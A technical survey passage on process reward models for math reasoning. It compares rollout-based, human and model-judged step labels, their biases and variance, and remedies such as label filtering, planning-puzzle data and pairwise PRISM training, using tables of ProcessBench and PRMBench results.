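Zhang and colleagues at Qwen trained otherwise similar PRMs on hard and soft labels. They collected about 500,000 problems, sampled six to eight solutions for each, and ran eight continuations from each step. The table compares the ProcessBench results of the resulting 7-billion-parameter PRMs with those of a PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels.

| Collection | F1, hard labels | F1, soft labels | F1, human labels | Error-free solutions accepted, hard labels | Error-free solutions accepted, human labels |
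|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 77.1 | 68.2 | 90.2% | 95.3% |
| MATH | 45.8 | 46.0 | 62.6 | 65.8% | 90.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 17.9 | 18.1 | 50.7 | 28.0% | 87.3% |
| Omni-MATH | 20.2 | 19.6 | 44.3 | 41.9% | 86.1% |

PRMs trained on rollout labels did better than those trained on human labels on school-level problems and much worse on everything else. The PRM trained on hard labels rejected more than half of the error-free solutions in the two hardest collections. This would be expected if its training data included correct steps that were labeled wrong because the completers could not finish the solution from them.

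Weak completers don't always produce harsh PRMs, though. The same Qwen model trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels was far too lenient, so the choice of training problems and solutions must also matter.

The formula may explain why hard and soft labels gave nearly identical results. The chance of a positive hard label rises whenever q rises, so with unlimited data, a PRM trained on either kind of label would rank steps in the same order. The scores would differ, but a suitable cut-off could correct for that. Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation, that heavy noise in both sets of labels hid any difference.

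The next experiment supports the second explanation. They labelled 3 million solutions and kept the 1.5 million on which a judging model agreed with the label about where the error was. Hard and soft labels performed about equally well before this filtering, but afterwards hard labels were clearly better at finding errors and in best-of-8. Once filtering has removed most of the repairable errors, a positive hard label usually means that the step is valid, but a soft label can still give a valid step 0.30 because the rest of the problem is difficult.

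Zhang and colleagues also varied how many of the eight continuations had to succeed before a step counted as correct. Using the 3 million solutions, they tried every threshold from 1/8 to 7/8. Results on both tests were best at 1/8, the most lenient threshold, and got worse as the threshold rose.

This may seem odd for a method that already gives positive labels to too many wrong steps. The table shows how the chance of a positive label changes for three of the earlier steps.

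| Successes required | Restatement (q = 0.50) | Repairable error (q = 0.20) | Correct step, hard problem (q = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 99.6% | 83% | 34% |
| 2 of 8 | 96% | 50% | 6% |
| 4 of 8 | 64% | 6% | Under 0.1% |
| 7 of 8 | 4% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

Requiring more rollouts to succeed before a step is labeled correct catches more errors but also rejects more valid steps, which usually far outnumber errors. Suppose 100 steps get eight rollouts each. Sixty are valid steps whose rollouts each have a 50% chance of reaching the correct answer, 20 are valid steps with a 5% chance, and 20 are errors with a 20% chance. Requiring one success mislabels about 30 steps, requiring four mislabels about 43, and requiring seven mislabels about 78.

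In the Qwen experiments, the researchers discarded everything after the first step labeled zero, so wrongly rejecting a valid early step also removed the rest of a good solution from the training data.

The most lenient rule, which accepts a step after one success, can mislabel more steps than a stricter rule. If the completer succeeds 95% of the time from every valid step, and 80 of 100 steps are valid, requiring one success mislabels about 17 steps, while requiring four mislabels only one. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), which studies problems that combine text and images, warns against positive labels that rest on very few successes. Those successes often come from later self-correction, it finds, so the steps affect training like wrong steps labeled correct.

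Other comparisons of hard and soft labels have produced different results from Qwen's. Luo and colleagues found that a PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps in a small test set correctly, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels. They removed very easy and very hard questions, which may have helped, because a soft label is more informative about a step when it doesn't mostly reflect the question's difficulty.

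Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, used 16 continuations per step. Hard labels did about as well as soft ones in some best-of-N tests, especially when N was large. The researchers suggest that hard labels reduce noise because the success rates are only estimates. They also propose a label that lies between the two:

label = (1/η) × ln(1 − q + q·e^η)

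This is their formula for the case where each continuation is either right or wrong. The constant η controls how far the label rises above q, the soft label. When η is close to 0, the label is close to q. As η grows, the label for any step with at least one success approaches 1, the hard label. With η at 2, the repairable error gets a label of 0.41, compared with a soft label of 0.20 and a hard label of 1.

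PRMs trained on the new labels beat those trained on soft or hard labels in most of the best-of-N tests. The researchers also used each PRM to choose training examples for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The Mistral model's accuracy on MATH problems rose from 28.6% to 30.1% with soft labels, 32.0% with hard labels and 32.8% with the new labels. These tests measure only whether final answers are correct, so they don't show whether the more optimistic labels make a PRM miss more errors.

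### Is the error variance or bias?

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, argue that the main problem with rollout estimates is variance, not bias. The number of successes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. The average of c / N is therefore exactly q, and its variance is

q(1 − q) / N

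If a step has a q of 0.50 and its label comes from eight rollouts, the label's standard deviation is 0.18, so labels of 0.375 and 0.625 are both common. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many rollouts. Sun and colleagues prove that no other unbiased estimate from the same rollouts has a lower variance.

To improve the estimate of a step's value, Compound Monte Carlo Sampling takes a weighted average of two estimates, one from rollouts that start after that step and one from rollouts that start after the next step. The second estimate is useful because a step's value equals the average value of the next steps that the completer might write. In a simulation, this reduced the variance about as much as increasing the number of rollouts from eight to ten.

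The proof is correct for soft labels as estimates of value. It doesn't cover hard labels, whose average is 1 − (1 − q)^8 instead of q. More importantly, a label can be an unbiased estimate of value and a biased estimate of validity. If v is 1 for a valid step and 0 for an invalid one, the average squared difference between the soft label and v is

(q − v)² + q(1 − q) / N

The table gives both terms for the four steps with eight rollouts.

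| Step | Gap between value and validity, (q − v)² | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | 0.25 | 0.031 |
| Repairable error | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Correct step, hard problem | 0.90 | 0.006 |
| Lucky 50 | 0.90 | 0.006 |

More rollouts reduce only the last column. Even with a million rollouts, the lucky 50 would still get a soft label of 0.95. Consistent with this, Xie and colleagues found that rollout labels agreed poorly with human labels however many rollouts they sampled.

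Variance does matter when the goal is to predict success. In best-of-32 on MATH500, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-based PRM reached 25.8% when trained with Compound Monte Carlo Sampling and 23.6% without it. A Qwen-based PRM scored 29.0% with or without the method. In beam search, the method added 1.4 percentage points for the Qwen-based PRM and 0.8 for the DeepSeek-based one. Sun and colleagues tested only final answers, so their results don't show whether the PRM approves invalid steps.

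Variance is also a serious problem for labels based on progress, which compare two noisy estimates. The software-testing study used such labels, and in its main setting a step counted as good if its success rate over eight rollouts was at least as high as that of the text before it. Requiring a higher rate made results worse, probably because it excluded useful steps that only preserved the chance of success.

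Chance alone would make both rules unreliable for a restatement. If q is 0.50 before and after it, the second estimate will be lower than the first 40% of the time, and the lenient rule would then reject the restatement. The second estimate will be higher another 40% of the time, and the strict rule would then credit the restatement with progress.

### Cleaning the labels

Ding and colleagues try to remove the effect of the completer's strength. They first measure how often the completer solves the problem from the beginning, a rate they call self-confidence. They then divide a step's success rate by it:

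adjusted label = the smaller of q / self-confidence and 1

If a completer solves a problem 80% of the time from the start but only 20% of the time after a certain step, the method labels that step 0.25, the second rate divided by the first. It uses these adjusted labels for the first step labeled zero and for the two steps before it, where the true error often lies. Earlier steps get ordinary hard labels. The method also trains only on problems that the completer solves fairly often.

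On ProcessBench, the share of solutions with wrong labels fell from 51.8% to 29.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 56.2% to 19.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. A PRM trained on 197,000 such samples reached an average F1 of 59.1, slightly above the 56.5 for the PRM trained on human labels. It still rejected many correct solutions to hard problems, accepting only 53.1% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 86.3% for the PRM trained on human labels.

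Ding and colleagues also examined 60 ProcessBench errors by type. Their PRM handled 15 of 20 calculation errors correctly, but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual ones. The sample is small and they didn't compare their PRM with one trained on human labels, so the gap may not come from the rollouts. Calculation errors are probably easier for any PRM to spot.

Xie and colleagues target repaired errors directly by having a judging model check whether each successful continuation explicitly corrects the step in question. If it does, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, label accuracy rose from 61.0% to 71.0% for labels from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 66.5% to 70.3% for those from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

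A PRM trained on the original labels had an average F1 of 30.4 on ProcessBench, and one trained on the corrected labels had 44.3. The accuracies published beside the 44.3 imply an F1 of about 47, so the gain may be slightly larger. The researchers then used the PRM's scores to revise its training data, replacing a label with the score wherever the two differed by more than a set amount, and trained it again. Three rounds raised F1 to 57.4. This revision helps when the PRM is right and the label is wrong, but it could also reinforce a preference that the PRM has already learned.

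In one of their examples, the task is to find the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. The solution divides by 3 and 7 and then treats the remaining 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on the original labels scored this step 88.9 out of 100. The one trained on corrected labels scored it 42.6, and the final version scored it 35.8. The original procedure would have given such a step a positive label if a completer later found the factor 13.

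A second example is less convincing. It is meant to show the original PRM giving a low score, 40.3, to a correct conversion of the base-3 number 212 to 23. But the published step writes the conversion as 2 × 3² + 1 × 3 + 1, which equals 22, and then evaluates it as 18 + 3 + 2. Unless this is a misprint, the low score was justified and the two later PRMs, which gave the step about 90, missed an error.

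Neither method removes the lucky 50. Its continuations reach the right answer without correcting anything, so nothing in them would lead Xie and colleagues' judge to reject them. If the completer usually solves a problem, Ding and colleagues use solutions with right answers as fully correct examples without checking their steps. They name the resulting false positives as a limitation.

Restatements also keep their high labels. They contain no mistakes for a judge to find corrected, and dividing by the completer's self-confidence can even raise their labels. A restatement at the start of a solution leaves the success rate equal to that self-confidence, so its adjusted label is about 1.

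## What do human step labels teach a model to overrate?

Human labels can teach a PRM to score useless steps as highly as useful ones, even when the labellers told them apart. PRM800K's labellers had a separate label for true steps that made no progress, but developers usually count that label as positive. PRM800K also contains little information about steps that follow an error, and far more correct steps than wrong ones.

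### How OpenAI collected the labels

Lightman and colleagues had a model based on GPT-4 write step-by-step solutions to MATH problems, and people rated each step positive, neutral or negative. In a talk about the project, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Lightman (2023) said that many of the labellers were graduate students in mathematics and physics. The labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because seeing one might have biased them towards one approach.

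The first phase produced about 5% of the labels. Labellers rated several candidates for each step, and the solution continued from a positive one, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Some solutions got stuck in endless neutral steps that "said reasonable things but made frustratingly slow progress". A search guided by a PRM could get stuck in the same way if the PRM scores neutral steps as highly as positive ones.

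In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and labellers stopped at the first negative step. In each of ten rounds, the current PRM ranked the solutions, and the researchers sent labellers the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers. They then retrained the PRM on the new labels.

These "convincing" wrong solutions were useful because each contained at least one mistake that the PRM had overrated. Lightman and colleagues couldn't afford to test the strategy at full scale. In a smaller simulation, they used their large PRM in place of the labellers and found that choosing convincing solutions was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing at random. But they measured efficiency by best-of-N accuracy, so the result doesn't show how many overrated steps the strategy corrected.

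### Where does a useless step fall?

Lightman and colleagues describe the neutral label in two ways. In the main text, it marks ambiguous steps, such as a subtly misleading step or a technically valid but poor suggestion. In the appendix, a neutral step is correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify. A positive step meets the same criteria and also makes progress towards the solution. By the appendix's definition, the restatement in the discount problem is neutral and the equation 0.8p = 40 is positive.

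The PRM800K instructions for labellers class restatements and empty encouragement as neutral. *VersaPRM* uses similar criteria, with "Good job!" as an example of a step that is merely OK. But the PRM800K instructions class going in circles, or repeating a pattern that should obviously stop, as negative. Other cases depend on judgment. If the problem is to find the last digit of 2^10000, listing the first few powers of 2 is positive, but listing more of them eventually counts as stalling, which is neutral.

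One solution in PRM800K shows how the labels work. The problem asks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000.

| Step | Human label | Label if neutral counts as positive |
|---|---|---|
| Restates the question | Neutral | Correct |
| Proposes factoring both numbers into primes | Neutral | Correct |
| Claims that 200,000 = 2⁵ × 10⁴ | Negative | Wrong |
| Thirteen further steps | None | None |

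The third step is wrong because 2⁵ × 10⁴ is 320,000. After the merge, the restatement and the announcement get the same label that a decisive calculation would get.

OpenAI trained its own PRM to predict all three classes (positive, neutral and negative) and counted neutral as positive only when scoring solutions. Suppose the PRM gives the restatement a 5% chance of being positive, 93% of being neutral and 2% of being negative. The restatement then scores 0.98, the same as an equation with a 93% chance of being positive and 5% of being neutral.

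Counting neutral steps as positive rather than negative made little difference when the PRM picked one of 1,860 finished solutions to each problem. When a solution's score was the product of its step scores, the PRM solved 78.2% of the 500 test problems with neutral counted as positive and 77.4% with neutral counted as negative, a gap of four problems. When the score was the lowest step score, the figures were 77.6% and 77.8%, a gap of one problem. The test doesn't measure how much merging neutral with positive hurts a search, where a neutral step competes with a positive one.

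Other developers merge the labels before training. Zheng and colleagues, who built ProcessBench, did this when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM on PRM800K. OpenAI's PRM has a separate output for the probability that a step is neutral, but this one does not.

The labelling rules may also favor easy steps over harder ones. A correct step counts as negative if a labeller can't easily verify it. A long calculation can therefore get a worse label than a restatement, which takes almost no checking.

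### Keeping neutral as its own class

ReasonEval, the model from *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, also learned from PRM800K but keeps the neutral class separate. It computes two scores for each step:

validity = P(positive) + P(neutral)

redundancy = P(neutral)

In the example above, the restatement and the equation both have a validity of 0.98, but the restatement has a redundancy score of 0.93 and the equation has 0.05. ReasonEval scores a whole solution by the lowest validity and the highest redundancy among its steps.

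The researchers built ReasonEval from seven base models and tested each version on 300 PRM800K solutions, half of which contained redundant steps. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen redundant step gets a higher redundancy score than a randomly chosen non-redundant one. Guessing would score 50%. The seven versions scored between 67.3% and 72.2%, while Math-Shepherd-7B, which only distinguishes correct steps from incorrect ones, scored 53.0%.

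This suggests that a PRM can learn to recognize useless steps if its labels distinguish them. But Math-Shepherd-7B learned from rollouts, so the two models differ in more than the number of classes, and the test solutions came from the same collection as ReasonEval's training data. A cleaner test would train two copies of one model on PRM800K, one with the neutral class merged and one with it separate, and compare how they score redundant steps.

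Redundancy was harder to detect than error, even when it had its own class. The same seven versions had AUCs between 80.0% and 92.8% for finding invalid steps. Base models that were better at mathematics tended to be better at finding errors, but not noticeably better at finding redundancy.

One reason may be that "useful" is hard to define. *PRO-Step* (2026) had one language model label the steps of systems that search for information, then had Claude Opus 4.7 apply the same criteria. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the models had to decide whether a step added useful information. The 0.12 is a rough figure because reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the 500 samples, and kappa can be low when nearly all steps get the same label.

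Counting neutral steps as valid helps ReasonEval find errors. When the researchers used P(positive) alone as the validity score, the AUC for locating invalid steps fell for all seven versions, from 80.0% to 67.1% for the weakest and from 92.8% to 89.6% for the strongest. Merging neutral with positive therefore makes sense for judging whether a step is valid, but not for judging whether it contributes.

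The researchers used ReasonEval's separate redundancy score to remove highly redundant solutions from a set of 10,000 training examples, keeping 71.9%. A Mistral model trained on the remaining examples solved 21.8% of MATH problems, compared with 20.3% when trained on random selections of the same size, and its solutions were about 9% shorter. In October 2026, *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* still used ReasonEval-7B to measure redundancy in shortened reasoning.

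### Steps after the first error

Labelling stops at the first error, so a solution's labels are either all 1s or a run of 1s followed by a single 0 (*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, 2025). Zheng and colleagues give the usual reason for stopping, which is that a step after an error can follow valid rules and still be on the wrong path.

A PRM trained this way gets few examples of steps that follow a known mistake. When it scores a whole solution, it therefore has little basis for scoring "so two shirts cost 96" after the false reversal.

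If a solution's score is its lowest step score, this gap does no harm as long as the PRM catches the original error. The gap matters more when a solution's score is its last step's score. Yang and colleagues used the last step's score to choose among 64 solutions per problem. A PRM trained on PRM800K picked a right answer for 71.2% of MATH500 problems, compared with 75.8% for one trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. Rollout labels also suit this task because they predict success.

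On their test of individual steps in long, self-correcting solutions, the PRM trained on PRM800K accepted 96.3% of the correct steps, but 36.0% of the steps it accepted were wrong. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels did slightly worse, at 38.7%. Both PRMs accepted many wrong steps, so ending the labels at the first error can't be the only cause.

In the earlier *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), people marked the first major mistake, and the researchers labelled that step and every later one incorrect. A ten-step solution with its first error at step four would get three correct labels and seven incorrect ones, compared with three correct and one incorrect in PRM800K. The older rule gives the PRM more examples of wrong steps, but it also teaches it to reject later steps that correct the mistake.

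### Errors that labellers miss

If a labeller finds an invalid step convincing and marks it positive, the PRM learns to accept it. Lightman and colleagues include an example of an error that shows how easily this could happen. Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball in each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents.

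The solution correctly counts 5 × 6 = 30 possible exchanges. It then counts only five ways to exchange balls of the same color, one for each color, and answers 1/6. But after Alice's move, Bob has two balls of the color she gave him and can return either one, so there are ten ways and the answer is 1/3. OpenAI's PRM missed the mistake. A labeller would have to notice the second ball to catch it, though the PRM's error doesn't show that a labeller would have missed it too.

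Knowing the correct answer helps, because a labeller who sees 1/6 knows that something went wrong. If the labeller still can't find the mistake, the instructions say to label the incorrect final answer negative. The false count then gets a positive label, and only the answer line gets a negative one. A PRM trained on many such cases would learn to give high scores to steps that contain the error and low scores only to the wrong answers that result.

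Under the labelling instructions, a labeller may mark an error late even when they understand it. In one example from the instructions, a solution to x² + x = 0 includes the condition "if x is not 0", divides by x and gives the answer x = −1. The labeller can rate the division positive because it states its condition, and rates only the answer negative, because it leaves out x = 0. This is reasonable, since a step after the division could still cover x = 0. But labels like these give a PRM little practice in spotting an omission before the end, which may contribute to the trouble PRMs have with missing premises.

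OpenAI screened its labellers with 30 test questions and admitted only those who agreed with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. It kept mixing in test questions during the second phase and removed labellers whose work became too unreliable. This 75% was an entry requirement, so it doesn't measure how often two labellers agreed on ordinary solutions.

ProcessBench gives a better idea of how often experts disagree. Zheng and colleagues report how often the first three experts to examine a solution gave the same result:

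| Collection | Solutions with an error | Error-free solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

These figures leave out the roughly 30% of solutions that the researchers discarded, mostly for lack of agreement. When those are included, the first three experts agreed on only about 46% of solutions. Agreement is lower for faulty solutions because the experts must both notice an error and choose the same step. Science problems pose a similar difficulty. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning with three annotators per solution, discarded about 15% of its solutions.

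ProcessBench's experts had reference solutions, which PRM800K's labellers lacked, but PRM800K's problems come only from MATH and are easier than the olympiad problems. The MATH row is therefore the closest comparison. Even there, the first three experts disagreed about four in ten of the faulty solutions that the researchers kept.

Some disagreement comes from different labeling rules instead of mistakes. *LeanPRM* (2026), which uses the proof-checking program Lean to label steps, marks the first step that lacks a justification. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. During training, the number of solutions in which LeanPRM's model flagged a step before the human-marked error rose from 158 to 379. The researchers suspect that the different rules explain most of this, but they haven't checked the early flags.

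*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) flipped some of PRM800K's labels at random and found that ordinary PRMs were highly sensitive to these errors, while generative verifiers were more robust. Human mistakes are probably less random than these flips, which contain no pattern for a PRM to learn. If labellers mostly miss errors that look plausible, the PRM can learn to rate such errors as correct.

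### Many correct steps, few correct solutions

In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, but only 14.2% of the solutions end correctly. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* explains that a solution counts as wrong after a single mistake, however many correct steps come before it. Both figures can therefore be true, but the 14.2% is low mainly because Lightman and colleagues deliberately chose solutions with wrong answers. In the first phase, where labellers steered the solutions, 85.1% ended correctly.

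The share of correct steps may be well above 73.1% if neutral steps count as correct, because they probably make up much of the remaining 26.9%. The training set has about 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions. If each wrong solution contributed one negative label, only about 8% of labels would be negative. The actual share is somewhat higher because labellers also rated alternatives to some steps. A high share of correct steps also fits the figures from Murugaboopathy and colleagues, in which labellers marked more than 90% of PRM800K steps correct across the length groups compared.

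Most PRMs learn from such labels by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, which for one step is

loss = −[y ln s + (1 − y) ln(1 − s)]

where y is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the PRM's score. For each step, training pushes the gap between the "correct" and "incorrect" logits in proportion to y − s. Suppose a PRM can't tell 1,000 steps apart and gives all of them 0.5. If 731 are correct, they push the score up with a total force of 365.5, and the 269 wrong steps push it down with 134.5. The score rises until the forces balance at 0.731. With a cut-off of 0.5, the PRM then accepts all 1,000 steps, including every wrong one.

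The imbalance also affects scores when the PRM can partly tell wrong steps from correct ones. Suppose a suspicious sign, such as an unexplained change in an equation, appears in 40% of wrong steps and 10% of correct ones. The table shows the score that minimizes the loss for a step with this sign.

| Share of correct steps in training | Score for a suspicious step | Accepted at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
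| 50% | 0.20 | No |
| 73.1% | 0.40 | No |
| 92% | 0.74 | Yes |

The sign is equally informative in all three cases, but the more correct steps the training data contains, the stronger the evidence of an error must be before the PRM rejects a step.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* argues that cross-entropy amplifies the imbalance. In these examples, the loss only reproduces the imbalance, and the cut-off amplifies it by accepting every step that has a 73.1% chance of being correct. The scores would be accurate for new steps with the same share of errors, and raising the cut-off can correct the leniency. With limited data, though, a PRM may also learn less about errors because it sees fewer of them.

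It is hard to tell how much of the leniency in existing PRMs comes from this imbalance. ReasonEval-7B, trained on PRM800K, accepts almost four in five wrong steps on PRMBench, as we would expect if the imbalance caused leniency. But GPT-4o, which was not trained as a PRM on these labels, also accepts about two in five when prompted to judge. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to train the same PRM several times on the same kinds of steps, changing only the share of wrong ones.

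Adding more wrong steps may teach a PRM to recognize one model's style instead of the errors, if most of the wrong steps come from that model. *PSPO* (2024) added steps from other models, such as Abel-7B, to get more negative examples, because most of the steps written by GPT-3.5 were positive.

### Human, model and rollout labels compared

Zhang and colleagues trained separate 7-billion-parameter PRMs on labels from people, a judging model and rollouts. The human labels came from PRM800K. For the other two, the researchers labeled the same 860,000 solutions twice, first with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge and then with rollouts. The first two result columns show accuracies averaged over ProcessBench's four collections.

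| Source of labels | Solutions | First errors found | Error-free solutions accepted | Average F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 41.7% | 89.8% | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Judging model | 860,000 | 31.1% | 96.6% | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 30.6% | 64.7% | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The PRM trained on the judging model's labels was the most lenient. It accepted nearly every error-free solution but found fewer than a third of the errors. The PRM trained on rollouts found about as many errors but rejected far more correct solutions. The PRM trained on human labels had the best F1 with less than a third of the data, but still failed to locate most errors.

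The order is reversed in best-of-8, but the three results are within one percentage point of each other, and a majority vote beat them all with 66.2%. Best-of-8 also rewards a PRM for choosing a correct answer reached through a mistake, which favors PRMs trained on rollout labels.

Only the last two rows of the table compare labels directly, because those PRMs learned from the same solutions. Replacing rollout labels with the judging model's labels raised F1 by 6.4 points. The PRM trained on human labels scored another 10 points higher, but that difference could come partly from the data. PRM800K covers only MATH problems, a GPT-4 model wrote its solutions, and the researchers chose many of those solutions because their mistakes were convincing. That selection may have helped the PRM find errors, regardless of who supplied the labels.

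Other differences should have favored the judging model's labels. The 860,000 solutions came from Qwen models, as did many of those in ProcessBench, while none in ProcessBench came from GPT-4. But people marked the first errors in ProcessBench, much as they did in PRM800K, which gives the human labels an advantage.

A PRM can also be much worse at finding errors than the model that labelled its training data, so label quality isn't the only limit. When Zheng and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to find errors and took a majority vote over eight attempts, it reached an average F1 of 61.2. The PRM trained on that model's labels reached 46.5. The vote, a different prompt and the larger model's ability to write out its reasoning may all have contributed to the gap.

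Researchers could separate the effect of human labels from that of the solutions by having people label a sample of the 860,000 solutions. They could then train one PRM on those human labels, another on the model's labels for the same sample, and a third on its rollout labels.

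## What reduces overrating, and at what cost?

Training a PRM to accept fewer wrong steps usually makes it reject more correct ones. Restatements and empty checks mostly keep their high scores, because most remedies target errors and these steps contain none. Some remedies correct for a single feature, as CoLD does for length. The others change the labels, the training objective, what the score means or how the PRM evaluates a step.

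### Filtering the labels

Zhang and colleagues at Qwen labeled each solution twice, once with rollouts and once with a 72-billion-parameter judging model. They kept a solution only if both methods placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of 860,000 solutions passed this filter.

If a solution to the discount problem contains the false reversal but the completer often recovers from it, the rollouts mark the step as correct, the judge marks it as wrong, and the filter drops the solution. The filter also drops many sound solutions to hard problems that the completer couldn't finish. Restatements stay in the data with a positive label because the rollouts and the judge both mark them as correct.

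The judge only partly solves the problem of the lucky 50. If it misses the error, the step stays in the data as correct. If it catches the error, the solution is removed from the data, so the PRM avoids training on a misleading example but still has no example of this kind of error labeled as wrong.

On ProcessBench, a PRM trained on the filtered data found errors much better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. So at this scale, adding rollouts to the judge reduced the amount of training data needed but did not improve error detection. The rollouts also take a lot of compute, since developers must run them before the filter can discard anything. With ten steps per solution and eight continuations per step, 860,000 solutions require about 69 million continuations.

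Qwen's released 7-billion-parameter PRM was trained on data filtered the same way. Its average F1 on ProcessBench is 73.5, compared with 61.2 for the judging model. It also finds more than half of the errors in solutions that reach the right answer, although the filter should have removed most such examples from its training data. Even with filtering, it still accepts 69.3% of the wrong steps on PRMBench.

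### Labels from planners and proof checkers

*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* takes labels from a program that can solve each problem exactly. The researchers generated 14,714 puzzles of eleven kinds, such as stacking blocks and moving cars by ferry. At each position, they sampled several moves, had the program grade them on the five-level scale from 0 to 1, and then made the best move. This produced about 985,000 graded moves without a graphics processor.

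A template turns each move into an English sentence. The researchers either mixed these sentences with an equal amount of ordinary training data or used them to continue training Qwen-PRM-7B. The table shows the effect on ProcessBench.

| PRM before adding planning data | Average F1 before | Average F1 after | Error-free OlympiadBench solutions accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, Math-Shepherd's labels | 30.4 | 44.0 | 95.9% | 81.1% |
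| Llama 8B, PRM800K | 46.9 | 49.3 | 31.3% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 7B, PRM800K | 60.6 | 62.9 | 56.0% | 53.1% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 73.6 | 85.5% | 81.1% |

The gain is large only for the weakest PRM, and some of that gain may come from having more data. The mixed training sets were twice as large, and the study has no control with extra data of another kind.

Training on the planning labels does seem to help PRMs recognize useless steps. A PRM trained on the puzzles alone scored 59.1 on PRMBench's redundancy category, compared with 49.0 for Qwen-PRM-7B. Strictness doesn't explain this, since a PRM that rejected a fifth of all steps at random would score about 50. But the puzzle-trained PRM had an average F1 of only 18.4 on ProcessBench, so it can't replace one trained on mathematics. Adding the puzzles to Qwen-PRM-7B's training raised its redundancy score by only 1.6 points.

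Qwen-PRM-7B improved more on circular reasoning, from 55.1 to 60.1, and on missing premises, from 57.6 to 60.2. The second gain makes sense because a move in a planning puzzle is allowed only if certain conditions hold, so steps that ignore those conditions are labeled wrong. The study also reports that sensitivity to detail fell from 75.5 to 60.2, but this looks like a scoring error. The fall comes from the category without any errors, where the score dropped from 99.7 to 49.9, as it would if the calculation averaged a near-perfect score for correct steps with a zero for wrong steps, even though the category has none.

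The same study also tried a change that takes fewer resources. It kept PRM800K's neutral label as a separate grade and trained the PRM to predict the grade as a number. The resulting Qwen PRM had an average F1 of 60.6, compared with 56.5 for an earlier Qwen PRM that counted neutral as positive. The new PRM found 48.4% of the OlympiadBench errors instead of 35.7%, but accepted only 56.0% of the error-free solutions instead of 87.3%. This may be because steps predicted to be neutral now score close to the cut-off and fail. The two Qwen models came from different teams, so other training differences may matter too. When the researchers trained both versions themselves, using Llama, F1 rose by only 1.6 points.

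Proof checkers can label validity more directly. A checker would reject the lucky 50 because 20% of 40 is 8, no matter how often a solver reaches the right answer from there. LeanPRM gets its labels this way, using the proof checker Lean. But a person or program must first translate each step into formal language, and proving a mistranslated step doesn't show that the original is valid. Lean is also stricter than human readers about missing justifications, but it still accepts restatements because they are true.

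### Comparing steps at the same point

The method called PRISM, from *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, changes the training objective. Ordinary training grades each step separately. PRISM takes a correct and a wrong step that could follow the same beginning of a solution, and minimizes

loss = −ln σ(r₊ − r₋)

where r₊ is the PRM's score for the correct step, r₋ is its score for the wrong one, and σ squeezes the difference into the range from 0 to 1. If the scores are 0.85 and 0.80, the loss is 0.67. Widening the gap to 0.50 lowers it to 0.47. The loss is the same whether the scores are 0.85 and 0.80 or 0.25 and 0.20, whereas ordinary training would push the first score towards 1 and the second towards 0.

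PRM800K contains alternatives for some steps, which gave the researchers about 26,000 pairs. They raised the total to about 220,000 by also pairing correct steps with later steps from the same solution and treating the later step as the wrong one. After "Let p be the original price", for example, the correct step might be "0.8p = 40" and the wrong one "so p = 50", taken from the end of the solution.

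PRISM treats the statement "p = 50" as wrong because it comes too early, although it is true and a quick reader could derive it at that point. The PRM therefore learns the usual order of steps as well as their validity, and could mark down a solver that skips obvious algebra. The damage seems small on PRMBench, where the score for accepting different correct solutions to one problem fell from 99.7 to 98.7.

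The researchers then sort the pairs by the gap between the two scores and train on the widest gaps first. They discard every pair in which the PRM scores the wrong step higher, because such pairs make training unstable. Discarding them removes the clearest cases of overrating from the training data. The final version uses about 132,000 pairs.

The table shows the results on PRMBench, starting from Qwen-PRM-7B.

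| Further training | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 69.3% | 65.5 |
| Separate grading, 132,000 pairs | 94.0% | 67.0% | 65.6 |
| Comparison, 12,000 pairs without early steps | 92.4% | 61.1% | 67.0 |
| PRISM in full | 87.3% | 47.1% | 68.0 |

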